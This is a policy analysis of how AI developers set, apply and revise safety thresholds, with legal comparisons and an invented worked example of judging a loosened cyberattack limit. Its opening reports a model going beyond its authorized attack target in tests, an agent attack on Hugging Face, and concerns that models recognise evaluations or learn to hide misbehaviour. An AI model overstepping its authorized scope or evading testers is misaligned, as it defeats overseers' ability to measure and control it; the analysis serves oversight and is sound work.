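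Tests of conduct are more vulnerable than tests of ability to a model recognizing that it is being tested. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorized to attack. According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may be more careful, but it may also have recognized a scenario that resembles a widely reported incident. OpenAI's system card for Astra acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what such results show.

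OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's coding work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Models have more difficulty identifying such realistic tasks as tests, which may be why the improvement looks smaller here.

Testers also cannot assume a model is safe when signs of misbehavior disappear. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It thinks settling that question would require deep access to the company's internal systems, and that testing the finished model from outside would not be enough.

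### "Cannot rule out"

When evidence is weak, some developers treat a threshold as reached until they can show that it has not been. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, and a developer can apply the rule without measuring the danger precisely.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included filters to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. These safeguards were meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as without it. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out the danger for Opus 4, though it had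 done so for every earlier model, and called the step precautionary and provisional.

OpenAI took a similar position on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared that Astra had reached the threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

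Both companies treated the threshold as reached, added safeguards and still released their models. Following the rule was therefore a fairly small burden. If Opus 4 was in fact harmless, Anthropic lost some money and its filters frustrated some biologists by blocking their questions. A developer would probably demand much better evidence if the same finding meant withholding a model from sale.

The rule also gives developers more reason to test, because a developer that has to rule out a danger gains nothing by having less data, unlike a reactor operator under the NRC's default. But as models outgrow the available tests, a developer can rule out less and less. If it applied the rule strictly, it would eventually have to treat every new model as having reached every threshold, and the thresholds would no longer distinguish between models. To prevent this, the developer has to say in advance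 what evidence would be enough to rule out a danger, and keep building tests hard enough to provide it.

### Whether developers apply the rule evenly

A developer is not obliged to use this rule for all of its thresholds. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. A model reaches it when Anthropic observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the change is plausibly due to AI.

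In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed-up from Anthropic's internal data. On the company's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, and nothing else is known, the chance that the true figure is 2 or more is about 40 percent, so nobody could rule out on that evidence that the threshold had been reached.

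Yet in the same week Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. Earlier estimates had been rising towards the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists speed-ups of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 from the documentation for two recent Claude models.

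METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic can defend its position on the grounds that the policy requires it to observe or expect a doubling, not just to be unable to rule one out, and 1.9 is less than 2. The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty in the comparison. METR measured against the period just before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research then, the increase over the rate before AI began speeding it up would be larger than 1.9. If Anthropic's index does not rise evenly with real capability, the figure could be too high or too low. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said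 it was hard to say exactly how much.

Anthropic resolved uncertainty in favor of caution for biological weapons in 2025, but did not obviously do so for acceleration in 2026. It could justify the difference, for instance if crossing the acceleration threshold creates less immediate danger, but it should then explain why the burden of proof differs between the two thresholds.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as High, the level below Critical, for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but places none of them at High for self-improvement. It appeared 13 days after METR failed to get a robust measurement of how well Sol, one of the models, handles long software tasks. METR's judgment concerned only the Critical level, so it doesn't support the claim that Sol was below High. OpenAI may have had good evidence of its own, such as its agents' low success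 rates on longer research tasks.

Outsiders cannot easily settle these disputes because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster and so increase the danger. That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold how the company interprets its own threshold. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. That report would be most useful if, before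 the next estimate arrives, it named the speed-up that Anthropic would need to rule out and the confidence it would require.

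## How AI thresholds are revised and who may revise them

Anthropic soon went further than "may imminently meet" and told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the acceleration threshold, in an amended filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling of the pace as well as an observed one.

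Nobody can check an expectation without the forecasts behind it, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic had also written the threshold, changed its wording twice since February and decided what would happen if it was met. Other developers have similar power over their own thresholds.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the officer oversees. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds no shares in the company but elects some of its directors. The policy's changelog goes back to the first version, from September 2023.

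When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that one early threshold had been a placeholder. A model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would originally have triggered stronger safeguards automatically, but under the revision it triggered further tests and faster preparation of those safeguards. The revision also dropped a sixfold safety buffer because Anthropic thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In exchange, Anthropic took on more of the burden of proof by requiring an affirmative case that each model is far enough from the thresholds. The 1985 reactor rule adds margin when data are poor, rather than removing it.

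On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a jailbreak (a way of getting around the filters) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. But one insider who stole the model and published it would also give everyone an unfiltered copy. The changelog gives no estimate of how likely an insider is to steal the model, or to publish it after stealing it, and both are needed to judge whether the risk is small enough to ignore.

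The third version, of 24 February 2026, changed much more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers do not. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The earlier policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable safeguards, but the new one makes the weaker commitment the default.

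Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, and to obtaining an outside review if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. In April it let the Trust demand such reviews and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI finds the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

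Three later versions changed the thresholds themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic revised the automated research threshold, which includes the acceleration threshold, and said that the new wording better reflected its intent. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold, introduced in March 2025, covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The current wording requires that a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. That seems harder for a model to meet, but the user now need only be a well-funded team rather than a state, so the overall effect is unclear.

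On 8 July Anthropic changed the acceleration threshold to require that the pace of progress be double both what it would have been without AI and the best pace before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to 60 percent of its best earlier pace without AI, and AI raises it to 120 percent, the threshold is not met, because AI has doubled the pace but the result is only 1.2 times the earlier best. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and the trend may stay steady if other factors keep slowing progress. The change fits that purpose, but it came a week before 15 July, and Anthropic's August risk report assessed the models as of that date. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking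 the threshold had not been crossed by then.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI called its first framework, published in December 2023, a living document. OpenAI's leadership decides on changes, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April, the day before OpenAI released its o3 model.

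Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. OpenAI had rated several earlier models as Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and was better handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but thought OpenAI was still responsible for its share.

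The second version also tightened some requirements. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the new version's attention to misaligned models inside the company and finds its structure more sensible than the old one's. But the critique objects that OpenAI did not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

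Under this version, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a danger if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

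OpenAI's conditions for making a change rule out doing so quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. They also let the least careful developer set the minimum standard, because OpenAI only has to exceed it. Once a dangerous model is widely available, almost any single release can seem to add little risk.

Anthropic's third version addresses the same problem but reverses the burden of proof. OpenAI keeps its safeguards at full strength until it confirms that a rival has been careless. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model for safety only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that all of them can make a strong safety case. When a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is often, OpenAI's rule keeps the stricter requirement, while Anthropic's lets the company decide for itself.

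OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), 11 days after it concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. It had already gone beyond the existing text by requiring monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases and a review before a model moves to each new stage, but OpenAI had apparently not yet published a new framework. In the meantime, its practice is stricter than its published rules, and it can relax that practice without issuing a new version of the framework.

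### Google DeepMind and Meta

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category, Google DeepMind added a threshold for it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that the threshold would cover models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The company based it on its own research into how AI manipulates people. It also began to require a safety review before large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, where previously it had reviewed only external launches. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch less extreme risks earlier.

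The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the dangers it covers. It focuses on two failures that Meta thinks many such disasters would have to involve: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta now also rates a model as critical if it introduces a new catastrophic risk that current methods cannot bound, which makes missing data a reason for caution.

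Meta softened the wording of what happens when a model is rated critical. Under the first version, developers had to stop development, while under the second they are to develop the model with mitigations. The practical difference may be small, since the first version also allowed work to resume once there were adequate safeguards.

Meta measures a model's contribution in its cyber scenarios against what attackers could do without any frontier AI, so a rival's careless release does not make Meta's model look safer. But Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level, and either can approve deployment. The director is also responsible for updating the framework under the officer's supervision, so the people who assess a model can also change the thresholds they assess it against.

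| Revision | What changed | Reason given | Evidence offered | Approved by | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Harm: persuasion removed | Does not fit the criteria for severe harm | Argument | Leadership | Looser |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Safeguards: may fall after a rival's release | The rival has already raised the risk | Argument | Leadership | Looser, on conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards: more insiders excluded | Jailbreaks are likelier than theft | Argument | Board | Looser |
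| Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 | Harm: manipulation added. Consequence: internal use reviewed | Models could manipulate people or escape control | Research on manipulation | Not stated | Stricter |
| Anthropic, Feb 2026 | Consequence: firm commitment becomes a plan | Pausing alone may not make the world safer | Argument | Board | Looser, with more disclosure |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | Proxy: automated research test reworded | Reflect its intent better | None | Board | Unclear |
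| Google DeepMind, Apr 2026 | Limit: earlier levels added | Notice lesser risks sooner | None | Not stated | Stricter |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Proxy: new test for novel weapons | Match the danger better | None | Board | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Proxy: overall pace must double | Capture runaway progress | Argument | Board | Looser |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 (announced) | Safeguards: more monitoring and isolation | Models are more capable | Hugging Face attack, tests of Astra | Not stated | Stricter |
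| Meta, version 2 | Harm: loss of control added. Consequence: "stop" becomes "mitigate" | Better understanding of risks | Threat modelling | Director and Chief AI Officer | Mixed |

### Knowledge or convenience

Developers say that their early thresholds were guesses, made before anyone understood the dangers, and that the thresholds have to change as knowledge grows. Critics reply that a limit cannot bind a company that loosens it whenever a model comes close to reaching it.

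The dates give the critics some support. OpenAI's second version came a day before a major release, Anthropic's security change came eight days before one, and Anthropic's July change came a week before the date of an assessment. All three loosened something, while OpenAI's August announcement, which also came at a moment of pressure, tightened the rules. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, at least three of four would loosen them about 31 percent of the time, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. People also tend to notice a threshold's faults when they have to apply it, as the NRC did when several reactor vessels approached its old limit.

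The evidence column shows that developers offered no new measurements for any of the looser revisions and defended each one by argument. Two of the three stricter revisions were based on research, an incident or test results. An argument can be sound, and Anthropic's July change did clear up a real ambiguity, but the NRC spent about a decade on new measurements and models before it relaxed its embrittlement limits. A developer that loosens a threshold because it knows more should be able to name what it has learned and publish it.

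These limits do have an effect, contrary to what the critics say. When Opus 4 and Astra came close to a threshold, their developers applied the threshold and added safeguards instead of raising it. Anthropic has now declared its acceleration threshold met, even though the July change had made it harder to meet. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

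Anthropic most weakened the consequence of reaching its acceleration threshold. Under its 2025 policy, if a model reached a similar threshold, Anthropic could not continue until the model had at least the next level of security, meant to stop theft by states. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and better attacks on its own filters. It reported in October that it had completed the last of these (*Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). These measures are useful, but the policy does not require Anthropic to stop if the others take longer than expected.

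Suspicious timing would matter less under a rule that, after any revision, the developer must assess its next model against both the old and the new version and publish both results. Any difference would show readers what the revision had permitted, and if there were none, nobody would need to ask about motives. Anthropic already lists changes to its thresholds at the start of its risk reports, so adding the old result would take little extra work. The rule would not work for a threshold that the developer abandoned because it could no longer test for it.

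### What the law fixes

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use computing power to decide which developers have duties, but none sets a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the law | 10²⁵ training operations | 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely as in California |
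| Main duties above it | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can move the line | The European Commission | The state legislature | The state legislature |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The Commission can amend the EU threshold when technology changes, for example when developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Its amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, a period they can extend. The legislators expressly granted the Commission this power to amend, whereas the General Court had faulted it for altering the Euro 6 exhaust limit without such a power. The Commission can also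 designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

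Developers calculate even this crude proxy themselves. The Commission's guidelines accept an estimate of training computation that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The error matters less than it would for a reactor, because developers can count operations far more accurately than anyone can measure danger, and crossing the threshold brings duties rather than a ban.

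The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and to allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. It does not prescribe the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it solves half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that its example does not necessarily reduce risk to an acceptable level.

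A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of how and why the framework changed, and the signatory must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code also requires every signatory to analyse four specified dangers, including manipulation. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must assess manipulation even though it removed that danger from its own framework. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

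California requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds and how they will update them. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the framework, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. But the law sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could comply by writing that a competitor had moved ahead.

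New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and the legislature dropped that ban in later amendments, which brought the law closer to California's. The ban would have set a vague legal risk threshold, and a court would probably have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

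These duties may not apply to the documents in the table of revisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for complying with the Californian and European rules. It states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the compute thresholds in those rules. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate compliance frameworks. If the legal duty to justify changes covers only the compliance document, a company could rewrite its better-known policy without having to explain why. One advantage of the separation is that a company can promise more than the law requires without making every promise legally enforceable.

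Anthropic's latest determination may have become public more because of securities law than AI law. A company that misleads investors in a share-sale filing can face lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Approval by a regulator

OpenAI's clause on rivals is the closest thing in these frameworks to an alternative criterion. It keeps the ordinary safeguards as the rule but lets the company meet a lower standard under stated conditions. The NRC wrote the conditions for its reactor alternative and had to approve each application, whereas an AI developer writes the criterion and the conditions, measures its own model and approves the result.

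The old reactor rule also stayed in force alongside the new one, so anyone could still check a vessel against it. When Anthropic replaced its 2025 commitment, nobody had to keep reporting whether its models would have met the old one.

Requiring regulators to approve changes has a serious drawback in a field that moves this quickly. The NRC took almost 16 months to approve the Palisades application and nearly six years to refuse NuScale's petition. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months of 2026, and some of the changes were improvements. A regulator that had to approve each version would either delay useful corrections or approve them without much thought.

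Regulators could reduce this burden by requiring approval only for changes that let a model pass more easily. A developer could then tighten a threshold or add a danger immediately. Someone would still have to classify mixed revisions such as Meta's, and developers would have a reason to call every change a clarification. Regulators could therefore require approval whenever any model, real or hypothetical, would fail the old version and pass the new one. Anthropic's July change would need approval under that test, although the company said the threshold had simply proved hard to define.

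*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, suggests legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people. A legal speed limit would need a definition of speed, and Anthropic has had to reword its own definition twice. The legislature would therefore have to let a regulator update the definition, or accept that it might soon be out of date.

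### Stating the risk itself

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. Campos and colleagues (2025) develop a similar idea in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer would state how much risk it tolerates, then translate that into pairs of measurable conditions, so that when a model's test results reach a given level, its safeguards must reach a corresponding one.

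California's law already specifies the size of the harm in such a threshold, but not its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers don't give a probability either. Meta allows further development of a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but a reader can't tell whether they meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

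The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities. Suppose a regulator set a limit of one chance in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to an attack on the scale of California's definition. An analyst might expect 0.1 serious attempts a year, give each a 1 percent chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and give those that do a 2 percent chance of succeeding. The product is one chance in 50,000 per year, which is within the limit. But each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 54 (10 raised to the power √3). The risk could then be as high as one in 930 or as low as one in 2.7 million. Because the limit falls within that range, whether the model passed would depend on who had the burden of proof.

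A capability threshold involves this uncertainty too, because whoever sets it must judge how much harm an ability would lead to. Readers see the ability but not that judgment. On the other hand, a published probability can look more scientific than it is, and a company that wants to stay under the limit can adjust any of the three figures. For now, Koessler and colleagues' compromise of using risk estimates only to inform decisions seems reasonable.

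Risk estimates are more useful for judging a revision, because many of the uncertain figures cancel. One could assess Anthropic's security change of May 2025 by comparing the ways to get an unfiltered model, without knowing how many people want to build a weapon or how competent they are. Suppose the chance of a serious jailbreak is 10 percent a year, and weaker protection against insiders raises the chance of theft from 1 to 2 percent. The total rises from about 11 to 12 percent, so the risk grows by roughly a tenth. If the chance of a jailbreak were only 1 percent, the same change would raise the risk by half. Anthropic could have published such a comparison with its revision, and outsiders could then have disputed two or three figures instead of the whole policy.

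## A worked revision of an AI threshold

A regulator can use the same before-and-after comparison to judge a single application. The developer, model, regulator and all figures in the case below are invented, but the test resembles a real one.

### The test and the result

The developer may release a model widely only after showing, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, that the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in fewer than 20 percent of runs. The regulator must approve any change to this limit.

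The real counterpart is AISI's 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). AISI ran its strongest models ten times each, with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per run. It ran several older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, so it had the least data at the token budget where models do best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the same network, also relies on five runs. The invented developer's 14 runs are therefore a fairly large sample for this kind of test.

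The developer chose 14 runs because that is the fewest with which a model can pass. Ten runs without a success give an upper confidence bound of 25.9 percent, and 14 give 19.3 percent. But with 14 runs, a model fails if it succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent, well under the limit, would pass only 49 percent of the time. With 30 runs, a model could succeed twice and still pass, and the same model would pass 81 percent of the time.

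The developer's model succeeds in 2 of 14 runs. The upper bound on its success rate is 38.5 percent, so the model fails, because the developer has to prove that the rate is below 20 percent. The result is weak evidence that the model is over that limit, since a model with a true rate of 10 percent would succeed at least twice in 14 runs 42 percent of the time.

The regulator should also ask how far the 12 failed runs got. In AISI's test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, although most of its runs failed. The bound is the same whether all 12 runs failed at step 5 or at step 31, but failures at step 31 would be more worrying.

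The developer now proposes an alternative limit of 40 percent for models released with its new safeguards, which filter dangerous requests and ban suspicious accounts. It argues that the safeguards compensate for the looser limit. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it released Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### Evidence that could justify 40 percent

If the limit doubles, the safeguards have to halve the share of attackers who get past them. Suppose whoever set the 20 percent limit assumed that one serious attacker in ten would get past the older safeguards. An attacker's overall chance of success at the limit was then 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent. To keep it at 2 percent with a limit of 40 percent, no more than one attacker in twenty may get through. The number of attackers doesn't affect this result, provided the release doesn't attract more of them.

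The developer reports that 12 contractors each spent a week attacking the new safeguards and that none got through. The 95 percent upper bound on the share who could get through is still 22 percent. Multiplying that by 40 percent gives 8.8 percent, more than four times what the old limit allowed. To show that fewer than one in twenty get through, the developer would need 59 independent attempts without a breach, or 93 with one breach.

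The new criterion also depends on two uncertain measurements instead of one. If each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 10 percent. The simplest correction is to calculate each bound at 97.5 percent confidence. The developer would then need 72 attempts on the safeguards with no breach, and its two successes in 14 would give a bound of 42.8 percent, which exceeds the limit it proposed. A joint calculation could be less strict, but the developer would have to specify it in advance.

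*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures how long it takes to evade the safeguards. Counting the attackers who get through would be cruder, because a determined attacker keeps trying and can publish a method that works. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what attackers would need. A red team, people hired to break the safeguards, then tries to get the AI model to fulfil them, and the developer plots how many requests each member gets answered against the hours spent. The developer adds time for every account the safeguards would have banned. It then uses a model of how long attackers are willing to persist to turn these curves into an estimate of risk, which it compares with a stated threshold.

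The estimate holds only if the red team is more capable on average than the attackers it represents and the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use. Testing must also continue after release, because new ways around the safeguards will appear. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer act before its risk forecast for the next month or so exceeds the threshold. Their example covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Criminal groups that attack company networks have more skill and money, so the invented developer needs a stronger red team than the one in the example.

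Before it gives the safeguards any credit, the regulator should also check whether the filters were on during the 14 runs. If they were, the two successes already reflect the filters' effect, and raising the limit would count that effect twice.

### A limit proposed after the result

Forty percent is the lowest multiple of five that would let two successes in 14 pass. With three successes, the bound would have been 46.6 percent, and the developer could have used the same argument to ask for a limit of 50 percent. With no successes, it would not have asked for a change. A developer that may choose the limit in this way can make any result pass.

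Drug regulators have the same difficulty with trials meant to show that a new medicine is not much worse than an existing one, because someone has to set the margin that counts as "much worse". The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that margins defined after a trial can be driven by its data. If no trial of feasible size could meet a proper margin, the EMA does not want the company to adopt an "arbitrary achievable margin" instead. A company planning a trial also may not justify a looser margin by assuming that its drug has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. It has to demonstrate them, and the regulator then weighs them against any loss of effectiveness.

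The AI developer's argument about safeguards is an assumed advantage of this kind. It could still be right, since an argument doesn't become false because it arrives late, and the safeguards really are new. The regulator can separate the argument from its timing by calculating the limit from the safeguards alone:

limit = 2% ÷ share of attackers who get through

If the developer proves that at most 5 percent get through, the limit is 40 percent, whatever the model scored. The trial with 12 contractors shows only that at most 22 percent get through, which gives a limit of 9 percent. The trial is too small to show much about how good the safeguards are, so it isn't a reason to lower the limit to 9 percent or to raise it.

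### One faulty run

The developer then reports that one of the two successes came from a faulty run, because staff had not fully reset the network after the previous one. Dropping that run leaves one success in 13 runs and a bound of 31.6 percent. The model still fails the original limit, but the developer could now ask for a limit of 35 percent instead of 40.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) gives rules of thumb for this situation in the chemical testing of medicines. A manufacturer may discard a bad result only if it observed and documented an event that can reasonably explain that result. If an investigation finds no cause, the result counts fully in deciding whether to release the batch. The FDA also wants manufacturers to set a maximum number of retests in advance, because its inspectors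 have found companies that repeated a test until it passed and ignored the earlier failures.

By this standard, the developer may drop the run if its logs show, for instance, that a password stolen in the previous run was still in a file the model opened. It may not drop the run because the model guessed a password at the first attempt, since real attackers sometimes make lucky guesses too. It also can't call the success an outlier. The FDA rules out outlier tests when the aim is to measure variation, and a success rate measures how often an uncertain event happens.

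The regulator should then ask whether anyone examined the 12 failures as carefully. A crashed server could have turned a success into a failure, and if staff forgot to reset the network once, they may have forgotten in other runs too. If the developer has no log of the fault, the regulator keeps the run.

### Fourteen fresh runs

At the regulator's request, an outside evaluator runs the test 14 more times and sees five successes. The table shows every bound so far.

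| Runs counted | Successes | Estimate | Upper bound | Below 20%? | Below 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | 2 in 14 | 14% | 38.5% | No | Yes |
| Developer's, one success dropped | 1 in 13 | 8% | 31.6% | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's | 5 in 14 | 36% | 61.0% | No | No |
| All | 7 in 28 | 25% | 41.9% | No | No |
| All, one success dropped | 6 in 27 | 22% | 39.2% | No | Yes |

Pooling all 28 runs is legitimate if both sets tested the same version of the model, with the same tools, token budget and scoring. Sharing a model name is not enough, because versions with the same name can perform differently. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview never completed a second simulated network called Cooling Tower, while a newer version did so in three of ten attempts.

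Chance alone could explain the gap between two successes and five. If every run had the same chance of success and there were seven successes in total, the two sets would differ by at least three successes 38 percent of the time. But that doesn't show the sets are alike. The evaluator would have needed eight successes for a standard test at the 5 percent level to detect a difference, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 percentage points in one direction to 49 in the other. The regulator can't determine from these counts whether the two set-ups match, so it has to compare the set-ups themselves.

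If the set-ups differ, the choice of runs depends on why they differ. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the full budget of 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. If the invented evaluator allowed a larger budget than the developer, its five successes show what an attacker willing to pay for that budget could do, and including the developer's smaller-budget runs would understate it. If the evaluator's network had a loophole that real networks lack, the evaluator should close it and repeat the runs.

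Here the set-ups match, so the regulator pools the runs but also publishes each set separately, because an average can hide failures and wide variation. In an FDA example, drug assays of 80, 85 and 105 percent average 90 percent, which is within the permitted range of 90 to 110, although two of the three tests failed.

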